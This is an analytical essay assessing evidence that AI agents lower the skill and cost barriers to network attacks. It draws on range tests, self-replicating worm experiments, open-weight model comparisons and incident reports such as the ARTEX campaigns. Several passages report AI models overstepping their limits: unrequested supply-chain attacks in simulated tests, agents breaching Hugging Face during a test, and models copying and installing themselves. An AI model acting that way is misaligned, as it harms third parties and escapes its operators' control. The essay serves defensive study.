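An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in the headlines is GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50, so an attacker should expect to need about three times as much time and money. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some articles compare those five hours of attacking with the five months AISI spent building the range. AISI has not published how long a human team takes to attack Zero Energy.

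These results are much clearer than those from The Last Ones. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts starts at 76 percent, and luck can't plausibly explain the difference between a model that succeeded every time and one that failed every time. But the interval applies only to further attempts on the same network. All twelve successes were on Zero Energy, so they can't show how many other hardened networks the model could break into.

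According to AISI, the models treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It matters for how well the result carries over to other networks, because an agent that can work out new techniques has a better chance on an unfamiliar target than one that only replays known techniques and stops when none of them fits.

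A setup mistake gave the models more access to the internal systems than AISI had planned, although they still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's conclusion that the models had started "from a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows only that the models can take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, not whether they could have got in from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting positions separately.

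### Attacks nobody asked for

In its range tests, AISI tells the model to attack. In September 2026, it published a test of whether models would also attack targets outside their assigned task. The test involved supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. The targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI ran the test in a fully simulated environment and used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

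The increase is hard to interpret because a model succeeded only if it went beyond its instructions and then completed the attack, so the percentage reflects both tendency and ability. Another test suggests that the tendency alone has not grown. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol (34 and 73, according to Socket). Ordinary coding is very different from a security exercise without filters, so both findings can be true. Perhaps Astra oversteps less often in everyday work but completes more of the attacks it starts.

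The September test is less relevant to the technical barrier than the ranges are, because a criminal can just tell the agent to attack. It matters more to anyone who uses such an agent for legitimate testing and relies on it to leave other people's systems alone.

### Defenders, stealth and failed attempts

The Last Ones has no defenders and few defensive tools, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and that it would build new ones with endpoint detection (software on each machine that looks for suspicious activity), active monitoring and real-time incident response. Monitoring and incident response need people, or another AI system, to watch the network and act.

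Zero Energy has only the first of these. It ran automated endpoint protection and safeguards such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators, and the Astra models got past all of them in every completed run. But nobody was monitoring the network. Help Net Security notes that AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later. Live defenders might have noticed an agent that spent 15 hours running experiments on their servers, but the test provides no evidence either way.

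The closest evidence comes from Horizon3's decoys, which fooled AI models about twice as often as they fooled human hackers. Decoys only help if someone responds when an intruder touches one, and a range without a security team doesn't test that response. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, likewise says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

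A response from defenders also changes what a failed attempt costs. On a range, a failure costs only the tokens. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is c/p. For a model that finishes 3 runs in 10, this is a little over three times the price of a single run, which most criminals could afford. On a real network a failed attempt may also alert the victim, who can then close the way in. Suppose a failure ends the attack with probability d and the attacker otherwise tries again. The chance of ever succeeding is then

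p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

With p at 30 percent and no detection, a persistent attacker always gets in eventually. If defenders catch one failure in five, the chance of getting in drops to 68 percent, and if they catch half, it drops to 46 percent. The formula leaves out attacks that defenders stop halfway through, so the real figures would be lower. The same agent can therefore be a much more serious threat to a neglected network than to one that people watch closely.

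On a range, the agent also doesn't have to find a target. The tester gives it access to the network and one clear goal. On Zero Energy the goal was administrative control of the research systems, and the agent did not have to steal data, keep its access or avoid being traced. The network is small and has no real users. It also uses no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network offers fewer ways in but is also easier to search.

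Haigh thinks the range may be better secured than many live company networks, which would make it harder to attack in that respect. He considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from an agency that regularly sees badly run networks.

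### When a test understates ability

All these omissions except the last make agents look more dangerous than they are. Testers can also underestimate a model. If they give it poor instructions, a weak harness or too few tokens, it may fail at something it could have done. Researchers call this under-elicitation.

AISI's token limits show how large the effect can be. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, but it allowed up to 100 million in its April runs on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Under a limit of 2.5 million, a run of that length would have stopped about 3 percent of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

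A fixed token limit can also distort the trend. AISI finds that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did. A low limit therefore holds back the newest models most, and the horizon without a limit has probably grown faster than AISI's curve. The limit makes results comparable across models, but a defender who wants to know what an attacker with a large budget could do needs a model's best score.

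Plotting progress against tokens spent helps guard against this error. If the curve flattens well before the budget runs out, more tokens would probably not have helped. If it is still rising at the end, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. The curves for The Last Ones were still rising, so AISI expects larger budgets would have produced better results.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI measured a large gap between Sol and Astra, but another tester might find a smaller one under different conditions. AISI describes the Astra results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and a better harness or a person steering the agent might improve them.

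A success is generally stronger evidence than a failure, because one completed run proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, while a failed run may only reflect how it was set up. AISI has experienced staff and good access to models but still had to raise its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. A company that concludes from its own quick trial that agents can't yet break into its network has much weaker evidence than AISI had.

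### From the best system to the least-skilled user

Zero Energy can be described by the four quantities that make up the technical barrier. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of $168 and 15.4 hours, almost all of it the machine's time. The instructions stated only the goal, so writing them took little knowledge of security. AISI had a pre-release model without its cyber safeguards and a working connection to the target network, access that an ordinary attacker could not have matched. According to Thesis9, OpenAI later released the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk requests and extra checks on customers who want broader access.

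The result is therefore strong evidence that skill and money are no longer the main obstacles for someone who already has an unrestricted model of this quality and a foothold in the network. It is weak evidence about everyone else, because AISI's engineers, not novices, chose the model, supplied the harness and kept the system running. According to AISI in Mathur's article, an attacker would still have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, use the model to gain initial access, and avoid or outpace the defenders.

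According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sceptics also noted that GPT-5.5, an earlier release, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating test scores as forecasts of damage. It is less convincing as an argument that the ability isn't real, because safeguards and attackers' habits can both delay harm.

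Tests of agents working alone become more relevant to novices as the agents improve. When an agent fails most of the time, only a skilled operator can rescue it. When it succeeds every time without help, a novice who can start it and leave it alone should do about as well as an expert. In RAND's re-test, an agent anyone could buy roughly reached that point on easier challenges. On a target like Zero Energy, a novice would still need the unrestricted model, and Haigh expects open-weight models of comparable ability during 2027.

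## Experiments on how little is needed to build an agent

The models that took over Zero Energy belong to OpenAI, which can refuse customers and monitor their use. Several research groups have instead built agents from models that anyone can download, on hardware ranging from a data-centre graphics card to $55 TV boxes. Their experiments provide evidence about the spread claim. A model that fits on one graphics card is now enough against poorly secured machines. It is much less clear how much expert work goes into the rest of the agent.

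### A worm on one graphics card

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on a vulnerability its makers had chosen in advance, so a single fix could stop it. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a group led from the University of Toronto, described a worm that generates a separate attack for each machine it reaches (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Their prototype ran on an open-weight model from 2025, which they did not retrain and which fits on one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

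The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The researchers also report that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The 73.8 percent figure seems to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

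The counts look reliable. Because the agent sometimes rewrote its own code, the researchers checked each machine independently instead of relying only on the agent's logs. But they had planted at least one vulnerability in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or endpoint detection software. On a company network where one machine in ten had such a flaw, the worm could infect far fewer machines and would waste time attacking the rest.

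Single attempts often failed. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, multiplies the success rates for finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and copying the worm across:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37.

The 53 percent figure gives each machine equal weight. Over all attempts, exploitation succeeded only 44 percent of the time, because the worm made more attempts on difficult machines. It could spread despite these failures because its copies kept trying. If attempts were independent, two tries with a 37 percent chance each would succeed 60 percent of the time, and five tries about 90 percent. After a week, 38 percent of the machines remained unreached, so the worm either ran out of time or encountered machines that this model could rarely break into. It also spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network.

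The group also set up three machines with vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given public information about the flaws, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An attacker therefore doesn't need a newer model to exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities, as long as someone has published enough about them. The test doesn't show that the agent could have found the flaws itself.

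### What a marginal cost of zero leaves out

Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost per infection at zero, since the worm runs on its victims' hardware. Marginal cost is the cost of one more machine once everything is in place. The average cost per machine is

F/n + c,

where F is what the attacker spends once, n is the number of machines and c is the marginal cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a harness takes 1,000 hours of work at $100 an hour. With c at zero, the average cost is $5,000 per machine if the worm reaches 20 machines and $5 if it reaches 20,000. F shrinks to almost nothing for people who download a harness somebody else has built, so a free framework like ARTEX can lower the barrier more than cheaper tokens do.

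The paper's main text gives no dollar figure for F and no count of hours. Six researchers worked on the prototype and had 30 graphics cards for their test network, so their success is little evidence that a novice could build one. They sensibly withheld much of the design to avoid helping criminals, but this means outsiders can't yet reproduce the result or judge how difficult the work was. The group plans to publish the test environment and to give vetted researchers access to the worm.

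In the 15 main runs, a shared pool of graphics cards ran the worm's model throughout, so the runs did not fully test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. The shared pool may also have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one card. In a separate test, the worm installed a working copy of its model on a machine that had its own graphics card in 22 of 32 attempts.

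### Fifteen TV boxes

An 80-gigabyte card is expensive, and few homes have one. Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post for Anthropic dated 12 October. The post covers several experiments that are easy to confuse with one another.

A model with N billion parameters, stored at b bits each, needs roughly N × b/8 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone. Even compressed to 4 bits, a model with 26 billion parameters needs 13 gigabytes, and the off-brand Android TV boxes Anthropic used had only 4 each. The researchers therefore split the model across 15 boxes, which cost about $825 in total. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

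In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get the software for running a language model working on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, including Macs, servers and small developer boards. Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, the same job would take this model 28 to 51 hours and the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours.

The third experiment combined the steps on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese developer Z.ai, spread an AI system to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but failed to carry them out in sequence.

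Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2, the model that completed the cycle, ran on a separate server because the simulated devices couldn't hold it, and that it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of them. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes GLM-5.2 as "copying itself over", which is therefore not quite accurate. The models small enough to fit on the devices couldn't complete the cycle. Nobody has yet shown a small model spreading itself across cheap household hardware.

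Compounding errors help explain why small models can do the individual steps but not the whole sequence. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability r, it completes the task with probability rⁿ. For a ten-step task, its chance of success is 11 percent if it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, 60 percent at 95 percent, and 90 percent at 99 percent. AISI similarly warned that success on every component of self-replication in RepliBench, its older test, would not guarantee success at the whole. The formula also implies that a fairly small improvement in each step can make complete attacks go from rare to routine. Single-step scores are therefore worth watching as an early sign of that change. Anthropic projects from past improvement that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

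Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 agent-years of work in total. The copies would share that work, and if the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, it would grow from one device to two million in 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Real growth would probably be slower. In Toronto, the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off as only the difficult ones remained.

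### The comparison with Mirai

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet, accepts that self-replicating models are coming but doubts that Anthropic has shown much that is new. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls. Mirai used no AI and was made up of devices such as home routers and internet cameras. In 2016 criminals used it in an attack that cut many users off from Amazon, PayPal and Twitter.

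In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bailey points out that Mirai already ran on devices with many different chips. Supporting each new type of chip took some human work. AI might now do that work, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way". The article adds that the test network was emulated and the exploit trivial. Bailey also objects to the word "self-replicating". He expects a real AI botnet to put a small program on each device, rather than a full copy of the model, and to send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

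According to Scripps News, the researchers had already acknowledged that they left the devices without password protection to make the exploit easy. Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly answered Bailey's other objections.

Because the exploit was easy, the eight-device experiment provides almost no evidence about an agent's ability to break into devices. The test on nine types of hardware involved no break-in, so this limitation doesn't affect it. The Toronto experiment provides some of the missing evidence, because its worm had to exploit many different vulnerabilities, but it needed a much more powerful machine to run its model. No published experiment has combined Toronto's break-ins with Anthropic's cheap hardware.

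Bailey's point about Mirai is correct, but I would not count it against the spread claim.

If AI takes over the work that specialists did for each new chip, attackers need less skill, even if the finished botnet does nothing new. Bailey expects AI to "change the economics between attackers and defenders". But the barrier to attacking these devices was already low. Kimwolf, a more recent botnet with no AI, infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes.

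Using a small program instead of a full copy, as he prefers, could also make such a botnet easier to stop. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator to be hard to shut down because it has no central point. But if most devices depend on instructions from a few machines that run the model, defenders can target those machines.

### Harness or model?

Toronto's worm copied itself using a model that fits on one graphics card, while Anthropic's small models couldn't complete a simpler sequence. The harness may explain much of the difference. Guan and colleagues' model kept making errors when it tried to install copies of the worm, so they built tools for that job. With those tools, the model installed copies on 88 percent of the machines it had taken over. They conclude that "harness design, not raw model capability, is the binding constraint".

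Write P(m, k) for the success rate of model m with harness k. Changing only the harness gives one difference, and changing only the model gives another:

harness effect = P(m, k₂) − P(m, k₁)

model effect = P(m₂, k) − P(m₁, k).

If the harness is the limiting factor, changing it should affect performance a lot, and changing the model should have little effect. The main Toronto runs used one model and one harness, so they can't measure either effect. The paper's failure data give some evidence that the model is the limiting factor. In 66 percent of failed exploits, the agent chose a suitable technique for the right vulnerability but wrote faulty code, which the researchers attribute to the limits of a small model.

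A better model can greatly increase an agent's success rate. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes agents that break into a machine through a web application and install a working model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, up from about 5 percent for Opus 4 in May 2025, according to The Decoder. The Claude models installed an open-weight Qwen model because they have no access to their own parameters. A commentator in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* puts the starting figure at 6 percent and says the pipeline was the same. If the harness stayed the same, the better model added about 75 percentage points.

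Studies that hold the model fixed give mixed results. In the student competition described earlier, the choice of agent design made little difference with weaker models. In a narrower test by Anthropic, copies of a model inherited notes from earlier attempts, and their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones, Scripps News reports. The notes gave the model information without changing the model itself, which fits Toronto's argument that a harness can supply knowledge a small model lacks. The typical gain was probably smaller, since 84 percent was the best generation's rate.

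Other evidence suggests that the harness matters, but it is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that models with no special cybersecurity training can carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines when given a new toolkit. Guan and colleagues cite a system called Incalmo, which succeeded in 37 of 40 test environments after its developers redesigned its framework. Neither result comes with a success rate for the same model without the improvement.

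Gains from more computing can also be mistaken for gains from a better harness. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online research summary, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 percent horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when testers reran the tasks it had failed, using a limit of 10 million tokens. Rerunning only the failed tasks gives the model a second attempt as well as a larger budget, so some of the gain would have appeared even under the old limit.

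The formula for chained steps suggests how these findings fit together. Suppose a harness notices each failed step and lets the model try once more, which raises the reliability of a step from r to 1 − (1 − r)². Over ten steps, the results are:

| Reliability of each step | Full task without retries | Full task with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | less than 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
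| 95% | 60% | 98% |

The harness helps most when the model is already fairly good. It can't make up for a poor one, and a very reliable model needs it less. Toronto's claim is therefore plausible for models in the middle of this range but too strong as a general rule.

### How far open-weight models trail

Few attackers can train their own model, so what they can do outside a developer's control depends on the best model they can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares new open-weight models with older closed ones. It measures the lag as the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the closed model it matches.

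On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

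The headline range understates how far V4-Pro was behind the frontier in sustained attacks. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the cyber range The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even then. AISI treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, but they are especially relevant here because autonomous attack agents are meant to carry out sustained attacks.

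If the frontier horizon doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind has this share of it:

2^(−L/D).

| Lag | Share if D = 4.7 months | Share if D = 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% | 71% |
| 6 months | 41% | 59% |
| 7 months | 36% | 55% |
| 10 months | 23% | 42% |

With AISI's February doubling time of 4.7 months, open-weight models have roughly 36 to 55 percent of the frontier horizon. If the best closed model can handle one-hour tasks at some success rate, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about 21 to 33 minutes at the same rate.

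The gap in ability can grow even when the lag gets shorter. If the frontier horizon was doubling every 8 months in 2025, as AISI first estimated, a lag of 6 to 10 months meant open-weight models had 42 to 59 percent of that horizon, slightly more than they have now. If it was already doubling every 4.7 months, they had only 23 to 41 percent and have since caught up somewhat. The second case is more likely because the revised doubling time covers the period since late 2024.

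Both calculations assume a steady trend, which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded in April 2026. If those models put the frontier at four times the old trend, for example, open-weight models would have only 9 to 14 percent of the frontier's horizon. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump. The lag behind a particular closed model can be measured only after an open-weight model matches it, so a published lag always describes an earlier frontier.

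Other assessments broadly agree. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but still behind the leading American models.

Safeguards did little to slow AISI's tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but stopped refusing when testers repeated it. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI developers and governments, told Engadget there is "nothing robust so far" to stop someone from using an open-weight model as a worm.

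The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker would pay less per success with V4-Pro than with Opus even if V4-Pro succeeded only one seventieth as often. The lower price doesn't help on a task the model never completes, and on The Last Ones both open-weight models stopped well short of the end on average.

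### Four indicators

These experiments suggest four measurements that would show the barrier moving. Researchers have published figures for three of them.

| Indicator | Recent figure | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model that passes | 27 billion parameters, at 33% success (Palisade Research) | Separate studies with different tasks |
| Cost per success | $0.28 to $15.17 per narrow task (AISI) | Occasional |
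| Months from frontier to open weights | 4 to 7 (AISI) | First published in July 2026, with more tests planned |
| Expert hours spent on the harness | None | Apparently nobody measures it |

The size of the smallest model that passes is hard to interpret without the task, the success rate and the harness. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model, running on a single graphics card, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts, while a slightly older Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6 to 19 percent. Model size is therefore a poor guide to ability across generations. To track the trend over time, testers could rerun one task with the same harness every few months and report the smallest model that succeeds half the time. They would also need to test with the best available harness, because attackers will use it.

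AISI's costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a comparison solved every time. This makes the costs comparable but leaves out failed attempts, which can make up most of an attacker's costs on harder targets. Dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successes would include them. AISI has published the cost and success rate of its Zero Energy runs, so it could report this figure for each new model on a fixed range.

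Of the four, the lag comes closest to being measured regularly. AISI says it will keep testing leading open-weight models, and that the next will be Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Separate figures for narrow tasks and cyber ranges would be more useful than a single span of months covering both, because V4-Pro's results on the two differed so much.

Hours of expert work on the harness would be the best measure of the skill required, and they would not be very hard to record. Researchers could give developers of known experience the same open-weight model and an isolated practice network, then log how long each took to build an agent that succeeded half the time. A second group could start from free harnesses already in circulation. The difference in build time between the groups would show how much expertise a newcomer no longer needs.

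## Reports of attacks that used AI agents

No study has measured how long an ordinary criminal takes to build an attack agent, but between November 2025 and November 2026 security companies published at least ten detailed cases of people they had caught using one. The cases leave little doubt that attackers have used agents against real organisations and stolen data with their help, but the attackers' level of skill is much harder to determine.

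### Espionage with Claude and ransomware by one person

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 and believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on around 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets, built the harness and made four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from scouting a network to attacking it.

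A percentage like this doesn't show how much the attack depended on people. If an agent issues 1,000 commands and a person makes five decisions, the agent has done 99.5 percent of the work by count, even if the attack would have failed without those five decisions. An agent that worked faster or issued more unnecessary commands would raise the percentage without reducing the skill the operator needs. Claude also reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its results. Anthropic could read the group's exchanges with Claude, which is better evidence of what the AI did than most investigators get. But it published no technical traces that other firms could look for in their own records.

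In July 2026, Sysdig reported a ransomware attack, known as JadePuffer, that involved a single operator instead of a state-backed team. Sysdig's claim that an agent carried out the attack from start to finish covers only the stages of the intrusion. Somebody still had to start the agent and would have had to collect any ransom. Because the techniques were old, the case supports the spread claim more than the frontier claim.

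In another incident that month, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Because the agents ran on a leading developer's models and computers, the breach is evidence of what frontier systems can do, not of what a low-skilled attacker can build.

### Two campaigns built within hours

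In September 2026, Google described a campaign to steal login details that Mandiant, its incident response company, had investigated in the second quarter. The attacker, who was probably after money, used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the campaign. AI agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose. Help Net Security reported that the campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The attacker had already broken into an organisation's cloud account and ran the agents from there. The six hours do not include that break-in, according to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*.

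This case comes closest to providing a measurement of build time. The six-hour build suggests that writing the software was not much of an obstacle for this attacker. But Google did not say how experienced the attacker was, and if they were a professional, we can infer little about how long a beginner would take.

The same month, the security firm GreyNoise reported a larger campaign, in which an attacker deployed hundreds of agents against servers running PaperCut, a printer management program. The agents used OpenAI's Codex harness with a DeepSeek model. According to GreyNoise figures reported by NDTV, they compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker took login details from 280 victims and more sensitive system secrets from 147. The attacker took just under four hours to get from an empty workspace to the first successful break-in. Once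 the wider campaign began, the agents broke into at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds.

The vulnerabilities were n-days, and TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the campaign started four days after they became public. An organisation that patches once a month would have had little chance of doing so in time. Unit 42's operator got into only three of more than 460 targets, while GreyNoise's attacker got into hundreds of organisations by concentrating on one widely used program.

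### The agent that Symantec captured

Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, which attackers seek out to run models at someone else's expense. In the summer of 2026, the operator of an attack agent sent the decoy the agent's full instructions. The instructions described about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The agent was meant to find targets, break in, steal databases and login details, install cryptocurrency-mining software, and reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned.

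The decoy did not execute the agent's tools, so Symantec's capture shows what the operator wanted the agent to do but not whether it would have worked. The limit of 100,000 actions is only a setting, and an agent that got stuck in a loop, as some did in the NeuroGrid competition, could reach it without achieving anything.

Symantec infers from the agent's design that it lowers the skill required, since an operator can "hand the model a goal and let it work". This is reasonable for people who receive the finished agent, but whoever assembled 74 tools into a working system probably knew a good deal about attacks. The agent lowers the barrier for others only if it works reliably and its makers share, sell or lose control of it.

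### ARTEX and other free frameworks

Attackers can already get such systems for free. Mandiant began finding ARTEX, the harness published in July, in its investigations in late August, and by November several companies had linked it to separate groups.

The security company CrowdStrike published one of the first cases on 7 October. Between late September and early October, an attacker used ARTEX to find vulnerabilities in South Korean financial companies and break into some of their services. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*. The attacker also asked Claude to help find places to sell the data. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably an individual in China and not a state group, according to iTnews' *ARTEX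 AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

Of the ARTEX cases, this is the best candidate for an attack by someone with modest skills, but the evidence is mixed. The attacker left configuration files and records of AI sessions in open folders on the internet, which looks amateurish, though someone careless about hiding their work can still be good at breaking into banks. But the attacker also combined ARTEX with a second harness and models from three developers, and CrowdStrike describes the campaign as using AI "alongside traditional offensive capabilities".

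Later in October, Microsoft attributed an attack on ConnectWise Cloud Backup to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with China. In several intrusions, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) covers a campaign that overlaps with this group's activity. In that campaign, the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep system access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*. Investigators confirmed break-ins and data theft at American and European companies.

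The same investigations also recorded failures. In some cases the agents lacked the permissions they needed, and in others security software stopped them from moving to other machines. In one intrusion, several agents seem to have overwritten each other's work. Reports that quote only the 15-minute case omit these failures.

The largest ARTEX campaign so far came from Vapor Panda, a spying group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021. Over 11 days in October, one ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. In its written report, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them, or under 5 percent. But the company told the news site CyberScoop that about 140, or roughly 70 percent, had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. The higher figure includes intrusions in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence.

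Transcripts recovered by CrowdStrike show that the operators picked targets and gave orders in Chinese, such as to collect administrator passwords or find machines without CrowdStrike's software. The agents chose and sent the individual commands. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that a human hacker types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the operator in the attack on a Greek government body also gave the agent keys from a 2022 export of the body's mail server, which the victim had probably never replaced. A beginner with the same harness and model would not have had those keys, so the description of the task T should include them, just as it should include the foothold AISI's models had on Zero Energy.

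Money was probably not an obstacle for Vapor Panda. The group mostly used DeepSeek models, and in one intrusion its planning agents processed about 1.4 billion input tokens. At the advertised prices AISI used for its range runs, that many tokens would cost roughly $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6.

In November, the security company Kaspersky described a smaller campaign in which the attackers divided the work differently, breaking in by hand and using an AI agent to save time afterwards. They used a free framework called CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. After breaking in, they explored for about a day and then waited two weeks before installing the agent. It mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it moved between machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour.

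Google has also seen attackers use two other free frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI. Attackers used CAIRN in intrusions against organisations that included American aerospace companies. One attacker used a customised version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026). Scanning is an early stage of an attack, so the PentAGI case shows only that the attacker was looking for a way in.

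### What the FBI's alert adds

The FBI said in its alert of 13 November that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, the strongest official statement about the skill required. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the FBI also said that ARTEX is particularly effective against systems that companies neglect, such as supplier portals and old services. That fits the South Korean case, in which the attacker got in through a loan enquiry service at one bank and a staff support system at another.

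The FBI's public examples don't establish the claim about skill. The FBI cited the South Korean thefts, which affected about 67,000 people, and the ConnectWise attack. Nobody has published an assessment of how skilled the South Korean attacker was, and Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to an established group. The FBI may know of less skilled users from cases it has not described. IBTimes UK notes that the FBI named no hospital or government department that attackers had breached with ARTEX, although the list of targeted sectors includes healthcare and government.

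The FBI later confirmed that the figure of 2,250 ConnectWise customers counts sign-in attempts, describing "attempted authentication against more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (Anews, *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide*, 2026). It also said the attack "exposed" customer environments, but this does not mean that anyone got into all of them.

### exploit_agent

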